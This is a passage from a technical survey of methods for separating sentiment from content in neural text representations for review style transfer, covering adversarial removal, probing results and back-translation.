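| β-VAE, to the most extreme value | 88.1% | 4.6 |
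| Triangle model, to a corner | 60.2% | 33.7 |

The triangle model keeps nearly three times as much of the wording at about the same success rate. Removing the first penalty lowers its success rate to 10.8%, and removing the second lowers it to 12.3%. The model can still change the content. One version turned "this place is super yummy!" into "this place is super slow and watered down", which adds a claim about the speed of service. The comparison with systems trained on labels is mixed. One of them beat the triangle model on Yelp for both sentiment (88.1% against 66.7% in that test) and BLEU (36.7 against 35.5), but its BLEU on Amazon reviews was only 0.6, against 35.4 for the triangle model.

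The triangle model trains without labels, but its design relies on a good deal of knowledge about text. The 16 numbers come from an average of pretrained word vectors, which discards word order but keeps a sentence's general meaning, while the 64 numbers come from a network that reads the words in order. When both parts read the words in order, every sentence collapsed to one corner. Xu and colleagues also needed 10 positive and 10 negative sentences to learn which corner stood for which sentiment. On news articles, a version with ten corners found the topics world, sports, business and science instead. The method seems to pick out whatever broad property dominates a collection, which in restaurant reviews is sentiment. These results don't rule out that the other 64 numbers also encode sentiment.

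### The sentiment unit

A language model trained to predict text seemed to have separated sentiment without labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a classifier to the network's final state, using reviews with sentiment labels, and found that one unit contributed far more than the others. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. They inferred that this unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

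Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the model generated text. At 1, the model wrote positive reviews, and at −1 it wrote negative ones, although some of these still contained praise, such as one that began "Great little item". They suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

But other units may also predict sentiment well. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted the sentiment unit and trained new classifiers on the remaining 4,095 units. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labelled sentences from film reviews, accuracy was 91.87% without the sentiment unit, 91.76% with all units and 88.52% with the sentiment unit alone. On IMDB, accuracy was 91.77% without it, 92.28% with all units and 91.46% with it alone. A random set of 100 units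 usually predicted sentiment better than the sentiment unit did. If the other 4,095 units represent content, they also carry nearly all the information about sentiment. The small gain from 92.30% to 92.88% when the other units are added is also what one would expect if they repeat the sentiment unit's information.

The generation test doesn't show separation either. The model wrote each review from scratch, so there was no original content to preserve when the sentiment changed. The network may not even store the sentiment of the whole review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of each treebank sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Averaging the network's states over the sentence, instead of using only the last one, kept accuracy at 89.13%.

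This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because both the data and the model have inductive biases. The training data were reviews, in which sentiment helps to predict the next character. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network's gates, which act on each unit separately, may make it more likely to store a concept in a single unit. They trained the network without labels, but needed labels to find the sentiment unit among the 4,096 units.

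### Assumptions that restore the guarantee

Another approach is to state the assumptions explicitly and prove that they make the factors identifiable. For example, one can assume that the factors are independent in each of several domains, such as restaurant and film reviews. In the example with the rotated axes, suppose that sentiment has a variance of 4 in a second domain, while topic still has a variance of 1. Topic and sentiment are still independent there, but y₁ and y₂ now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Requiring the factors to be independent in every domain therefore rules out the 45° turn.

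Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, object that methods of this kind typically need twice as many domains as the code has dimensions, which would be 160 domains for an 80-dimensional code. They also object that these methods often assume content and attribute are independent, whereas praise for food uses words like "tasty" and praise for films uses words like "thrilling". Yan and colleagues instead let the attribute depend on the content, and let that dependence differ between domains.

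Their guarantee depends instead on how much of a text each factor affects. They represent a sentence as a list of numbers, several for each word, and count how many change when a latent factor changes. Each attribute factor must affect fewer numbers than each content factor. This is plausible for tense, which mostly shows in the verbs, and for sentiment when it depends on a word like "delicious". The process that turns factors into text must also be smooth and invertible, so that the text determines its factors, and the factors' effects must vary enough from one text to another.

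Under these assumptions, Yan and colleagues prove that a model recovers the content if it reproduces the distribution of texts exactly while its attribute code affects as few numbers as possible. If changing the attribute code also changed the true content, it would alter every number that the content affects, which is more than necessary. A second theorem shows that the model recovers the attribute as well if it also minimises the overlap between the effects of its two codes, provided that no content factor affects every number that an attribute factor affects, or vice versa. Both proofs need only one domain.

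MATTE builds on the triangle model and was trained on text from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Yahoo. It replaces the exact counts with penalties on how strongly each code affects the decoder's output. An invertible network splits the attribute code into two parts, one that depends on the content and domain and one that is independent of them. To change the sentiment, MATTE replaces only the independent part, so the new wording can still suit the subject. Given "This guy is an awful actor", the triangle model called the guy "very flavorful", while MATTE produced "This guy is an amazing actor!"

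The results on Yelp show what each assumption contributes. Each of the last three rows adds one component to the row above it.

| Version | Intended sentiment | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle model | 14.5% | 51.5 |
| With domains, content and attribute independent | 61.9% | 25.7 |
| With domains, attribute depends on content | 22.1% | 49.0 |
| Plus penalty on the attribute code's effects | 13.2% | 56.3 |
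| Plus penalty on overlapping effects | 33.7% | 49.1 |
| Plus limit on the content code's size (full MATTE) | 34.3% | 50.1 |

Yan and colleagues take the rise in BLEU from 49.0 to 56.3 as support for their first theorem, but it could also reflect a model that changes less of the text, since the success rate fell from 22.1% to 13.2%. The gain from the overlap penalty is better evidence, because the success rate more than doubles while BLEU stays close to its value before either penalty was added. The full model still produces the intended sentiment in only about a third of cases, whereas a system trained with labels succeeded 82% of the time, with a lower BLEU of 32.1. Human judges ranked MATTE's output best more often than that of two other unsupervised models, but gave it only 1.99 out of 5 for reversing the sentiment. The triangle model's success rate of 14.5% is far below the 60.2% that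 Xu and colleagues reported. Differences in training data and classifiers may explain part of that gap, so success rates from the two studies aren't comparable.

The guarantee depends on conditions that text meets only roughly. Words are discrete, so the process that produces them isn't smooth. A sarcastic review can also express its sentiment through the whole text rather than a few words. Even where the conditions hold, the theorems recover the attribute code only as a block, so sentiment, tense and anything else with a small effect on the text may be mixed inside it. Yan and colleagues use the same code to change tense. To make a sentence positive, they replace its code with the average code of 100 sentences labelled positive, which also overwrites anything else the block held about the original sentence.

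## How do labels and adversaries push sentiment out of the content code?

When every training sentence has a sentiment label, the training losses can require the attribute code to represent sentiment, so the model doesn't have to learn on its own which property belongs there. But the reviews are still unpaired, so the training data contains no examples of the rewriting the model should learn. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021) link much of the work on separating style from content to this shortage of paired texts in their survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*.

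Sentiment labels are easy to get because customers provide them as star ratings. Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, counted Yelp reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer than three as negative, and gave every sentence the label of its review. After dropping long reviews and sentences of more than 15 words, they had 350,000 positive and 250,000 negative sentences. Some of these sentences express little sentiment themselves. For example, "Came here with my wife and her grandmother!" is labeled positive, presumably because the reviewer enjoyed the meal.

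### Three early designs

In *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) gave the decoder of a variational autoencoder both the main code and an attribute variable that the user sets to positive or negative. A classifier learns sentiment from labelled sentences, and the decoder learns to write sentences from which the classifier can recover the variable. The classifier's input is the decoder's word probabilities, because a choice between whole words gives no gradient. This classifier helps the decoder, so it isn't an adversary. Another loss trains the decoder to write sentences from which the encoder can recover the main code. With that loss, switching the variable turned "the film is strictly routine!" into "the film is full of imagination." Without it, "the acting is bad." became "the movie is so much fun." The model produced the requested sentiment 85.1% of the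 time after training with 2,837 labelled sentences, and 70.7% of the time with 250. But the extra losses train only the decoder. The KL term penalizes information in the main code, which somewhat discourages the encoder from repeating the sentiment there, but no loss checks whether it does.

Shen and colleagues assume that positive and negative sentences have the same distribution of content. Their encoder turns a sentence and its label into a content code, and their decoder turns a content code and a label into a sentence. In the aligned version, an adversary learns to distinguish the codes of positive sentences from those of negative ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The cross-aligned version has two adversaries, which compare the decoder's internal states on rewritten sentences with its states on real sentences of the target sentiment. A classifier found the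 intended sentiment in 48.3% of the aligned model's rewritten sentences and 78.4% of the cross-aligned model's. Hu and colleagues' model reached 83.5%, but human judges found its rewriting satisfactory about as often as the cross-aligned model's (41.0% and 41.5%). Shen and colleagues observed that Hu's model often changed the sentiment by writing a completely new sentence.

Real reviews probably violate the assumption of shared content. In the earlier example, 80% of food reviews and 40% of service reviews are positive, and the two topics are equally common. Two thirds of the positive reviews are therefore about food, but only a quarter of the negative ones are. If the rewritten positive reviews match the distribution of the negative ones, at least 42% of them must have changed topic from food to service.

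Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer in Text*, trained an adversary to predict the attribute from the content code, and trained the encoder to make that adversary as uncertain as possible. One version of their model has a separate decoder for each attribute value, and the other has a single decoder that receives a learned vector called a style embedding. In turning titles of scientific papers into news headlines, separate decoders produced the target style 84% to 99% of the time, compared with at most 60% for style embeddings, but style embeddings preserved more of the content. On Amazon reviews, separate decoders were better at both producing the target style and preserving content. Within each version, the settings that changed the attribute more often also lost more content.

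### Four losses on a divided code

Unlike these designs, the model of John and colleagues encodes the attribute from each sentence, instead of keeping one fixed vector or decoder per sentiment, and has losses for content as well as sentiment. Two losses train the 8-number attribute code s to hold sentiment and the 128-number content code c to hold content, and two others discourage each code from holding the other's information.

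The requirement for sentiment uses a logistic regression classifier that reads s and gives each label l a probability y(l | s). The encoder and the classifier train together to lower

R₁ = −Σₗ t(l) log y(l | s)

where t(l) is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other, so R₁ is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability.

In place of content labels, John and colleagues again use a bag of words, which records a sentence's words regardless of order, without very common words or those on a published list of sentiment words. "The pasta and the salad were great" leaves "pasta" and "salad", each with a share t(w) of one half. A second classifier predicts these shares from the content code, and training lowers

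R₂ = −Σ_w t(w) log y(w | c)

The copying loss doesn't make R₂ redundant, because it can be just as low with the pasta in the attribute code.

The other two losses involve adversaries. One predicts the sentiment from the content code, with probabilities a(l | c), and the other predicts the words from the attribute code, with probabilities a(w | s). The encoder learns to raise the entropy, or uncertainty, of both predictions:

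H₁ = −Σₗ a(l | c) log a(l | c)

H₂ = −Σ_w a(w | s) log a(w | s)

If J_AE is the autoencoder's own loss, the model as a whole minimises

J = J_AE + 10 R₁ + 3 R₂ − H₁ − 0.03 H₂

John and colleagues chose the weights by trying a range of values and keeping those that worked best on validation data. For each small batch of sentences, training then goes through three steps:

1. The sentiment adversary learns to predict the label from c, while the encoder stays fixed.
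2. The word adversary learns to predict the words from s, again with the encoder fixed.
3. With both adversaries fixed, the encoder, the decoder and the two classifiers behind R₁ and R₂ change to lower J.

To change a sentence's sentiment, John and colleagues encode it, replace its attribute code with the average attribute code of all training sentences with the target label, and decode the result. Mild and furious complaints therefore receive the same positive code when they are rewritten as praise.

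The list of sentiment words largely determines where the line between sentiment and content falls. Troiano and colleagues group the method with those that separate the two inside the code, but note that the list also makes it partly a method of removing words from the text. A list cannot cover everything that reveals an opinion. One negative Amazon review reads "my husband said it was obvious so i had to return it". "Return" expresses no opinion by itself, so a list would probably leave it in, and R₂ would require the content code to keep a word that reveals the complaint. *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2020) uses mutual information instead of a list.

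### Why the encoder raises the adversary's entropy

Suppose the sentiment adversary reads a content code and gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1. The entropy of this prediction is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats

The entropy is highest when both probabilities are 0.5, where it equals ln 2 = 0.693. If the encoder changes the code so that the adversary predicts probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy rises to 0.500, and each such increase lowers J.

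Shen and colleagues instead train their encoder to raise the adversary's loss. The two aims reward different behaviour once the adversary starts making mistakes.

| Probability the adversary gives the correct label | Adversary's loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.325 |

An encoder can be trained to raise either the adversary's loss or the entropy of its predictions. The loss is highest when the adversary is confidently wrong, but a code that reliably produces wrong answers still contains the sentiment, and a new classifier could recover it by learning the opposite rule. Entropy is highest when the adversary gives every label equal probability. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) compared the two aims on photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, where the code should identify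 the person but not the lighting. Both versions identified the person 89% of the time. A new classifier identified the lighting correctly 57% of the time when the encoder had raised the adversary's loss and 40% when it had raised the entropy, which is still about twice the rate expected from random guessing.

Roy and Boddeti also prove that, for a fixed encoder, the best possible adversary outputs the true probability of each label given the code. The average entropy of its predictions is the uncertainty about sentiment that remains once the content code is known. Raising this entropy lowers the mutual information between sentiment and the code by the same amount. If 60% of sentences are positive and 40% are negative, the average entropy can't exceed 0.673 nats, and it reaches that value only when the code carries no information about sentiment.

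The adversaries in John and colleagues' model are weaker than that because they are linear classifiers and learn from each batch only once before the encoder changes again. Like the linear probe in the four-review example, they can miss sentiment even when the code fully determines it. They would then output 0.5 for every review, which gives the highest entropy.

When the content predicts the sentiment, even a perfect adversary can't remove the sentiment without losing some content. Roy and Boddeti point out that if the wanted and unwanted attributes are related, the encoder can't do as well as possible on both, and the compromise depends on the weights. Moving the sentiment adversary from certainty to complete uncertainty improves J by at most 0.693. The word loss R₂ has a weight of 3, so the encoder gains nothing from hiding the sentiment if doing so raises R₂ by more than 0.23 nats. Losing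 "return" from the code could easily raise R₂ by more than that.

An image experiment in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. The method also divides the code in two and puts a predictor and an adversary on each part. It changes the entropy loss to concentrate the adversary's uncertainty on labels that are easily confused with the correct one. In one test, the code should reveal which of 20 groups an object belongs to, such as fish or trees, but not which of the five kinds within that group. The predictor identified the group 82% of the time, and an adversary identified the exact kind 16% of the time, compared with 1% for blind guessing. Guessing among the five kinds in a correctly identified group would give 16.4% (a fifth of 82%), so the apparent leakage is roughly what revealing the group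 makes unavoidable.

### How much sentiment stays in the content code

John and colleagues trained new logistic regression probes on the finished codes from both the plain and variational versions of their model. The last row of the table divides the content code's improvement over the majority-class rate by the attribute code's improvement.

| | Yelp, plain | Yelp, variational | Amazon, plain | Amazon, variational |
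|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-class rate | 60.2% | 60.2% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Probe on content code | 65.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 69.3% |
| Probe on attribute code | 97.4% | 97.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Content code's improvement as a share of the attribute code's | 15% | 26% | 53% | 61% |

They interpret the scores as success because the content code does only "slightly better than majority guess" and adding it to the attribute code doesn't improve the prediction. That is a fair summary of the plain model on Yelp, less so of the variational one, but it is hard to defend for Amazon. On Amazon, the content code improves a probe's accuracy over majority guess by more than half as much as the attribute code does, and with 2,000 test sentences, a margin of 16 to 18 points is too large to be chance. The attribute code's lower score on Amazon probably reflects the labels more than the code, because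 a separate classifier applied directly to the sentences also reaches only 82%.

The attribute code predicts sentiment as well alone as it does with the content code, so the content code adds no new information about sentiment. The content code may still contain sentiment information, however, because a second copy of the same information would not improve the prediction.

These scores may also understate the leakage. The probes are the same kind of classifier as the adversary used to train the encoder, so they test for sentiment in the form that the encoder was most directly trained to remove. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (2018) found that a new classifier easily recovered sentiment from another adversarially trained code. But some of what the probes detect may be legitimate content, such as products that people often return.

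It is also unclear how much sentiment the adversary removed. For models trained with fewer losses, John and colleagues show scatter plots of the codes but no probe scores, so the 65.8% can't be compared with a score from a model without the adversary. A probe on the variational content code is still right almost 70% of the time, even though positive and negative sentences look thoroughly mixed in the full model's plots of the content code, which reduce 128 dimensions to two.

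John and colleagues don't report how well the attribute code predicts the words, either. The model that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained with labels used the same kinds of requirements and entropy losses, and its attribute code still held many of the restaurant facts. The small weight on H₂ suggests that John and colleagues' model may have a similar problem, but this is uncertain because the two models used different data.

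### What each loss contributes to rewriting

John and colleagues measured the effect of each loss by rewriting Yelp sentences with the variational model. Accuracy in the table is the share of outputs that a classifier assigned to the target sentiment. Word overlap is the number of words shared by the original and the output, divided by the number that appear in either, excluding sentiment words and very common words. Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency, and it is lower when a simple language model predicts the output better.

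| Losses besides J_AE | Accuracy | Word overlap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0.472 | 40 |
| R₁ | 76.7% | 0.331 | 41 |
| H₁ | 78.2% | 0.230 | 35 |
| R₁ and H₁ | 91.2% | 0.171 | 23 |
| All four | 93.4% | 0.473 | 32 |

Without the extra losses, replacing the attribute code hardly ever changes the sentiment, so the decoder must be getting it from the content code. Adding either sentiment loss is enough to make the replacement change the sentiment more often. H₁ works even though it doesn't involve the attribute code, probably because the decoder still needs the sentiment to reproduce the review, and the attribute code is the only other place to store it.

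The two sentiment losses together damage the content. Word overlap drops to 0.171 while perplexity improves, which suggests that the model produces fluent sentences that have little to do with the original. Adding the two content losses restores the overlap to 0.473, almost the same as for the model without any extra losses. Since the model without extra losses rarely changed the sentiment, much of the remaining loss of wording seems to come from the autoencoder's imperfect copying rather than from the edit.

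Accuracy also depends on which words the bag includes. If it leaves out common words but keeps sentiment words, accuracy falls from 93.4% to 83.6%, because R₂ then requires the content code to store the words that the adversary is meant to remove. If the bag includes every word, accuracy falls to 82.2%. The model still changes the sentiment of most sentences even when it is trained to keep sentiment words in the content code.

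The next table compares the full model with two of the earlier designs. Six people rated the Yelp outputs from 1 to 5 on how well they changed the sentiment and how well they kept the content.

| Model | Yelp accuracy | Yelp overlap | Amazon accuracy | Amazon overlap | Rated sentiment | Rated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style embedding | 18% | 0.67 | 40% | 0.36 | 1.67 | 3.84 |
| Cross-aligned | 78% | 0.21 | 61% | 0.02 | 3.63 | 3.07 |
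| Divided code, plain | 88% | 0.55 | 72% | 0.35 | 3.67 | 3.64 |
| Divided code, variational | 93% | 0.47 | 82% | 0.20 | 4.32 | 3.73 |

The style embedding keeps the most content largely by leaving sentences unchanged, copying 24% of them word for word. The divided code clearly beats cross-alignment on every measure here, but its advantage over simpler methods is smaller. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), which deletes sentiment phrases from the text and needs no adversary, reached 86% accuracy and an overlap of 0.52 on Yelp, though on a somewhat different split. On Amazon it changed the sentiment only 43% of the time.

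John and colleagues also measure content by the cosine similarity between averaged word vectors, a method that Fu and colleagues introduced, but they warn that it isn't sensitive. Fu and colleagues' own check supports the warning, since two Amazon sentences picked at random score 0.863 out of a maximum of 1. The divided-code models score 0.90 and 0.92 on Amazon.

Individual outputs show details that are lost in the averages. The plain model turned "the waitresses are friendly and helpful" into "the guys are rude and helpful", which replaces the waitresses and reverses only half of the opinion. The variational model turned the same sentence into "the waitresses are rude and are lazy". For a sentence about an outstanding lunch buffet, the plain model produced a complaint about eggs, while the variational model called the food "mediocre at best" and didn't mention the buffet.

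On both collections, the variational model changes sentiment more reliably than the plain one, but its content code also leaks more sentiment. This could happen if the decoder takes sentiment from the attribute code and makes little use of the copy in the content code. The variational model's smoother code space may also make the changes more reliable, because an average attribute code is less likely to land in a region where the decoder wasn't trained.

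## Does adversarial training remove the sentiment, and does rewriting need it removed?

The leakier of John and colleagues' two models also rewrote more reliably, so leakage may matter less for rewriting than the designers of these systems assumed. Other experiments also suggest this. Adversarial training often leaves much of the attribute in the code, and systems that aren't designed to remove it rewrite at least as well.

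### An adversary that fails and a probe that succeeds

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, wanted to know whether adversarial training could stop a hiring or credit program from using the race, gender or age of a text's author. No public data on such decisions had the labels they needed, so they substituted two harmless tasks with tweets. The program predicts either whether a tweet's deleted emojis were positive or negative, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. In this experiment, the code should keep the sentiment and lose the author's characteristics. Every label splits the tweets evenly, so guessing is right half the time.

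The encoder turns a tweet into a vector. One classifier predicts the task label from that vector, and an adversary predicts, say, the author's race. Between the encoder and the adversary is a gradient-reversal layer, which passes the vector on unchanged but multiplies the adversary's training signal by −λ on its way back. The encoder therefore changes in the direction that raises the adversary's loss. In effect it minimises

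L(task) − λ L(adversary)

with λ = 1 in the standard setup.

After 50 passes through the training tweets, the race adversary for the emoji task was right 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same tweets, which was right 56.0% of the time. For the other pairs of task and attribute, the adversary was also near 50% and the probe well above it.

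| Task | Attribute | Probe, no adversary | Probe, standard adversary | Probe, best strengthened adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Mention of a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | – |
| Mention of a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| Mention of a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 53.2% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the excess over guessing in the first row, but only a small part of it for gender and age. To strengthen the adversary, Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to up to 8,000, raised λ to up to 5, and trained several adversaries at once from different starting weights. No setting worked best in every case, and combining them did not help further. Strong adversarial pressure also damaged the main task. With λ = 5, the emoji classifier never rose above guessing, and with ten adversaries it could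 not learn at all.

Adversarial training failed to remove all information about authors even from the encodings of training tweets, not just new ones. When Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested probes within the training set, accuracy was still between 58% and 64%. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, the race probe reached 59.7%. The tweets that were most consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, such as "Bestfrand". A rare word appears in few training steps, so the encoder has few chances to learn to remove the information it carries about the author.

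Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned what these probes had found. They repeated the mention task with age and gender. They first tested the probes on tweets from the same collection by people who were not in the training data, then applied them, without retraining, to texts from other collections.

| Test texts | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
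|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection of tweets | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another set of labelled tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Outside the original collection, most of the scores are close to 50%, except for age on blogs, where the probe did better after adversarial training than it had on the original tweets. The scores without an adversary also fall, from 67.9% to about 51% for age, so the low scores elsewhere can't be attributed to the adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on patterns specific to one collection, such as a word that its younger authors happened to use. They also showed 28 people ten tweets for which the probes had predicted the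 author's gender most confidently, and the ratings did not differ significantly between male and female authors.

Elazar and Goldberg showed that an attribute can still be readable when the adversary performs at chance. Barrett and colleagues call their own results "orthogonal" to that finding. They warn that if a probe succeeds only on texts from the collection it was trained on, the pattern it found could not bias decisions about the next group of applicants. But a failed transfer is weak evidence that the attribute is absent, because a probe trained on the blogs might have found age through different words. Barrett and colleagues also did not test race, which had the largest leaks. The race labels came partly from the tweets' wording, so some link between words and label was built in.

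This objection probably applies less to sentiment than to age or gender. An author's age affects a tweet indirectly, whereas a review is written largely to express an opinion, and words like "delicious" and "rude" express the same opinion across collections.

### Why the adversary misses what a probe finds

Subramanian, Lample and colleagues ran the test on sentiment in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (published at a 2019 conference as *Multiple-Attribute Text Rewriting*). Like the style-embedding version of Fu and colleagues' design, their model has a single decoder that receives the code and a sentiment label. They trained the model with seven different weights on the adversarial loss. After each run, they trained a new probe, with the same design as the adversary, on the finished model's codes.

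| Weight of the adversarial loss | Adversary's accuracy during training | New probe's accuracy on test reviews | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.45% | 93.8% | 4 |
| 0.001 | 85.04% | 92.6% | 8 |
| 0.01 | 75.47% | 91.3% | 16 |
| 0.03 | 61.16% | 93.5% | 32 |
| 0.1 | 57.63% | 94.5% | 37 |
| 1 | 52.75% | 86.1% | 33 |
| 10 | 51.89% | 85.2% | 33 |

Raising the adversarial weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers the adversary's accuracy by almost 32 points but does not lower the probe's. The probe's accuracy drops only when the weight reaches 1, and raising the weight to 10 lowers it by less than one further point. At the highest weight, the adversary's accuracy of 51.89% suggests that the sentiment has been removed, but the probe's accuracy is still 85.2%. If the two labels are equally common, the adversary's accuracy guarantees only about 0.001 bits of information about sentiment, whereas the probe's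 guarantees about 0.4 bits out of a possible 1. A classifier given the reviews themselves was 97.7% accurate.

The adversary and the probe have the same architecture, so a difference in size can't explain the gap. But the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. Suppose the code is a single number, and the encoder gives praise +1 and complaints −1. The adversary learns that numbers above zero mean praise. The encoder can then swap the signs, which makes the adversary wrong about every review. The adversary learns the new rule, and the encoder swaps the signs back. Averaged over many rounds, the adversary is right about half the time, although the sign reveals the sentiment in every round. A probe trained after the encoder has stopped changing only needs to learn the final rule.

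Real encoders change less abruptly and in many dimensions at once, but the first row of the table shows a small version of the same effect. With a weight of 0, the adversary has no influence on the encoder but still scores four points below the probe, probably because the encoder keeps changing as it learns to reproduce reviews. At higher weights, the encoder also changes in ways that directly counter the adversary's current rule.

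### Rewriting with the sentiment still in the code

Subramanian and colleagues concluded that a rewriting system doesn't need a sentiment-free code, and built one without an adversary. They define content as whatever in a text does not depend on the attributes, and train the model with two tasks that need only labelled, unpaired reviews. In the formula, x is a review, y its true label, e the encoder and d the decoder:

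L = λ₁ Σ −log p(x | e(x′), y) + λ₂ Σ −log p(x | e(x̃), y), where x̃ = d(e(x), ỹ)

The first term is denoising. The training program corrupts the review into x′ by deleting some words and shuffling others, and the model learns to restore the original. The second is back-translation, a method from machine translation. The model rewrites the review as x̃ using a randomly chosen label ỹ, then learns to turn x̃ back into the original.

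One of their Yelp examples begins "frozen hot chocolate with peanut butter cups = amazing". In the denoising task, the encoder might receive this sentence with "amazing" removed and "frozen" and "hot" swapped. The code then describes the drink but carries little of the opinion, so only the positive label indicates that the missing word should be praise.

In the back-translation task, the model first rewrites the complete sentence with the negative label. The finished model's version begins "frozen hot chocolate with peanut butter? horrible." The encoder then reads this complaint, the decoder receives the positive label, and the training target is the original praise. The model therefore creates its own pairs of sentences with opposite sentiments, and the target is always the one a person wrote. The word "cups" is missing from the complaint, so the decoder has to guess it. Most of the other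 words about the drink remain, so training rewards the decoder for copying them.

Back-translation also explains how the decoder can overwrite sentiment that is still in the code. In ordinary copying, the sentiment in the code always agrees with the label, so the decoder can use either. During back-translation, the requested label ỹ is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the original review was. Once the rewrites match their requested labels, the sentiment of x̃ therefore does not predict the sentiment of the target, while the label y always matches it. A decoder that used the copy in the code would make more mistakes, so it learns to follow the label. The weight λ₁ also falls from 1 to 0 over the first 300,000 training steps, leaving back-translation as the only task. The copy in the code then does little harm, as in Zhang and Sugiyama's example of a decoder that ignores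 superfluous copies.

The model rewrites a review more literally when the decoder receives more detail about the original. With a separate vector for every word, it tends to copy the review or replace single words, but with one vector for the whole review, it changes the sentiment easily and loses content. Subramanian and colleagues merge the vectors in groups of five words, keeping the largest value in each dimension, and can adjust the balance between changing sentiment and keeping content by changing the group size.

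The next table compares the model with earlier systems on short Yelp sentences. A classifier again measures accuracy, but BLEU here measures overlap with human-written rewrites.

| System | Accuracy | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style embedding | 18% | 16.7 | 56.1 |
| Cross-aligned | 72% | 6.8 | 53.0 |
| Hu and colleagues' model | 85% | 20.6 | 232.0 |
| Delete, retrieve, generate | 79% | 16.0 | 66.6 |
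| Adversary, no back-translation | 71% | 15.7 | 35.1 |
| Back-translation, highest accuracy | 87% | 14.6 | 26.2 |
| Back-translation, intermediate | 85% | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Back-translation, highest BLEU | 74% | 31.2 | 49.8 |
| Original sentence, unchanged | 13% | 30.6 | 40.6 |

The intermediate setting equals or beats every earlier system on accuracy and BLEU. Only a system that retrieves whole sentences written by people had better perplexity (7.4), and its BLEU was just 1.3. The highest BLEU score is weak evidence of good rewriting, since an unchanged sentence scores almost as high. Human judges preferred the new model's output 54.4% of the time and the delete-and-retrieve system's 20.8% of the time. They judged that 69.7% of the new model's sentences had the intended sentiment, compared with 81.4% of rewrites by people.

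Subramanian and colleagues then added or removed one component at a time. The table gives results for full Yelp reviews of up to 100 words and for the short sentences. Self-BLEU measures overlap with the original review rather than with a human rewrite.

| Version | Full reviews: accuracy | Full reviews: self-BLEU | Short sentences: accuracy | Short sentences: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 87% | 54.5 | 80% | 25.8 |
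| Adversary added | 86% | 45.5 | 78% | 25.1 |
| Back-translation removed | 86% | 32.8 | 69% | 16.4 |

Adding the adversary to the full-review model lowers self-BLEU by nine points and doesn't improve accuracy. On short sentences, adding it makes little difference. Removing back-translation hurts performance far more in both settings. This is good evidence that an adversary is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that a code free of sentiment would be worse for rewriting, because the earlier table gives little reason to think the adversary removed the sentiment.

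Overwriting also does not guarantee that the content survives. The model turned a complaint that advised readers to find other restaurants in Las Vegas into praise for "the best and most authentic indian food in vegas", although the complaint had not mentioned Indian food. When the model learned to change restaurant category and the author's gender as well as sentiment, its accuracy on sentiment stayed at about 88%, but self-BLEU, which measures overlap with the original review, fell from 54.5 to 31.6.

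### Editing a mixed code

Some methods go further and depend on the sentiment being in the code. Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, train an autoencoder with no division between content and attribute, and separately train a classifier C to read the sentiment from its code z. To rewrite a sentence, they calculate how each number in the code should change to make the target label y′ more probable, and take a step in that direction:

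z* = z − w ∇L( C(z), y′ )

Here L is the classifier's loss if y′ were the correct label, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the code, and w sets the size of the step. The classifier's weights stay fixed. The program repeats the step, shrinking w each time, until the classifier assigns the code to the target label. If that fails, it starts again with a larger w. If an adversary had removed the sentiment from the code, the classifier could do no better than guess, and its gradient would not help change the sentiment.

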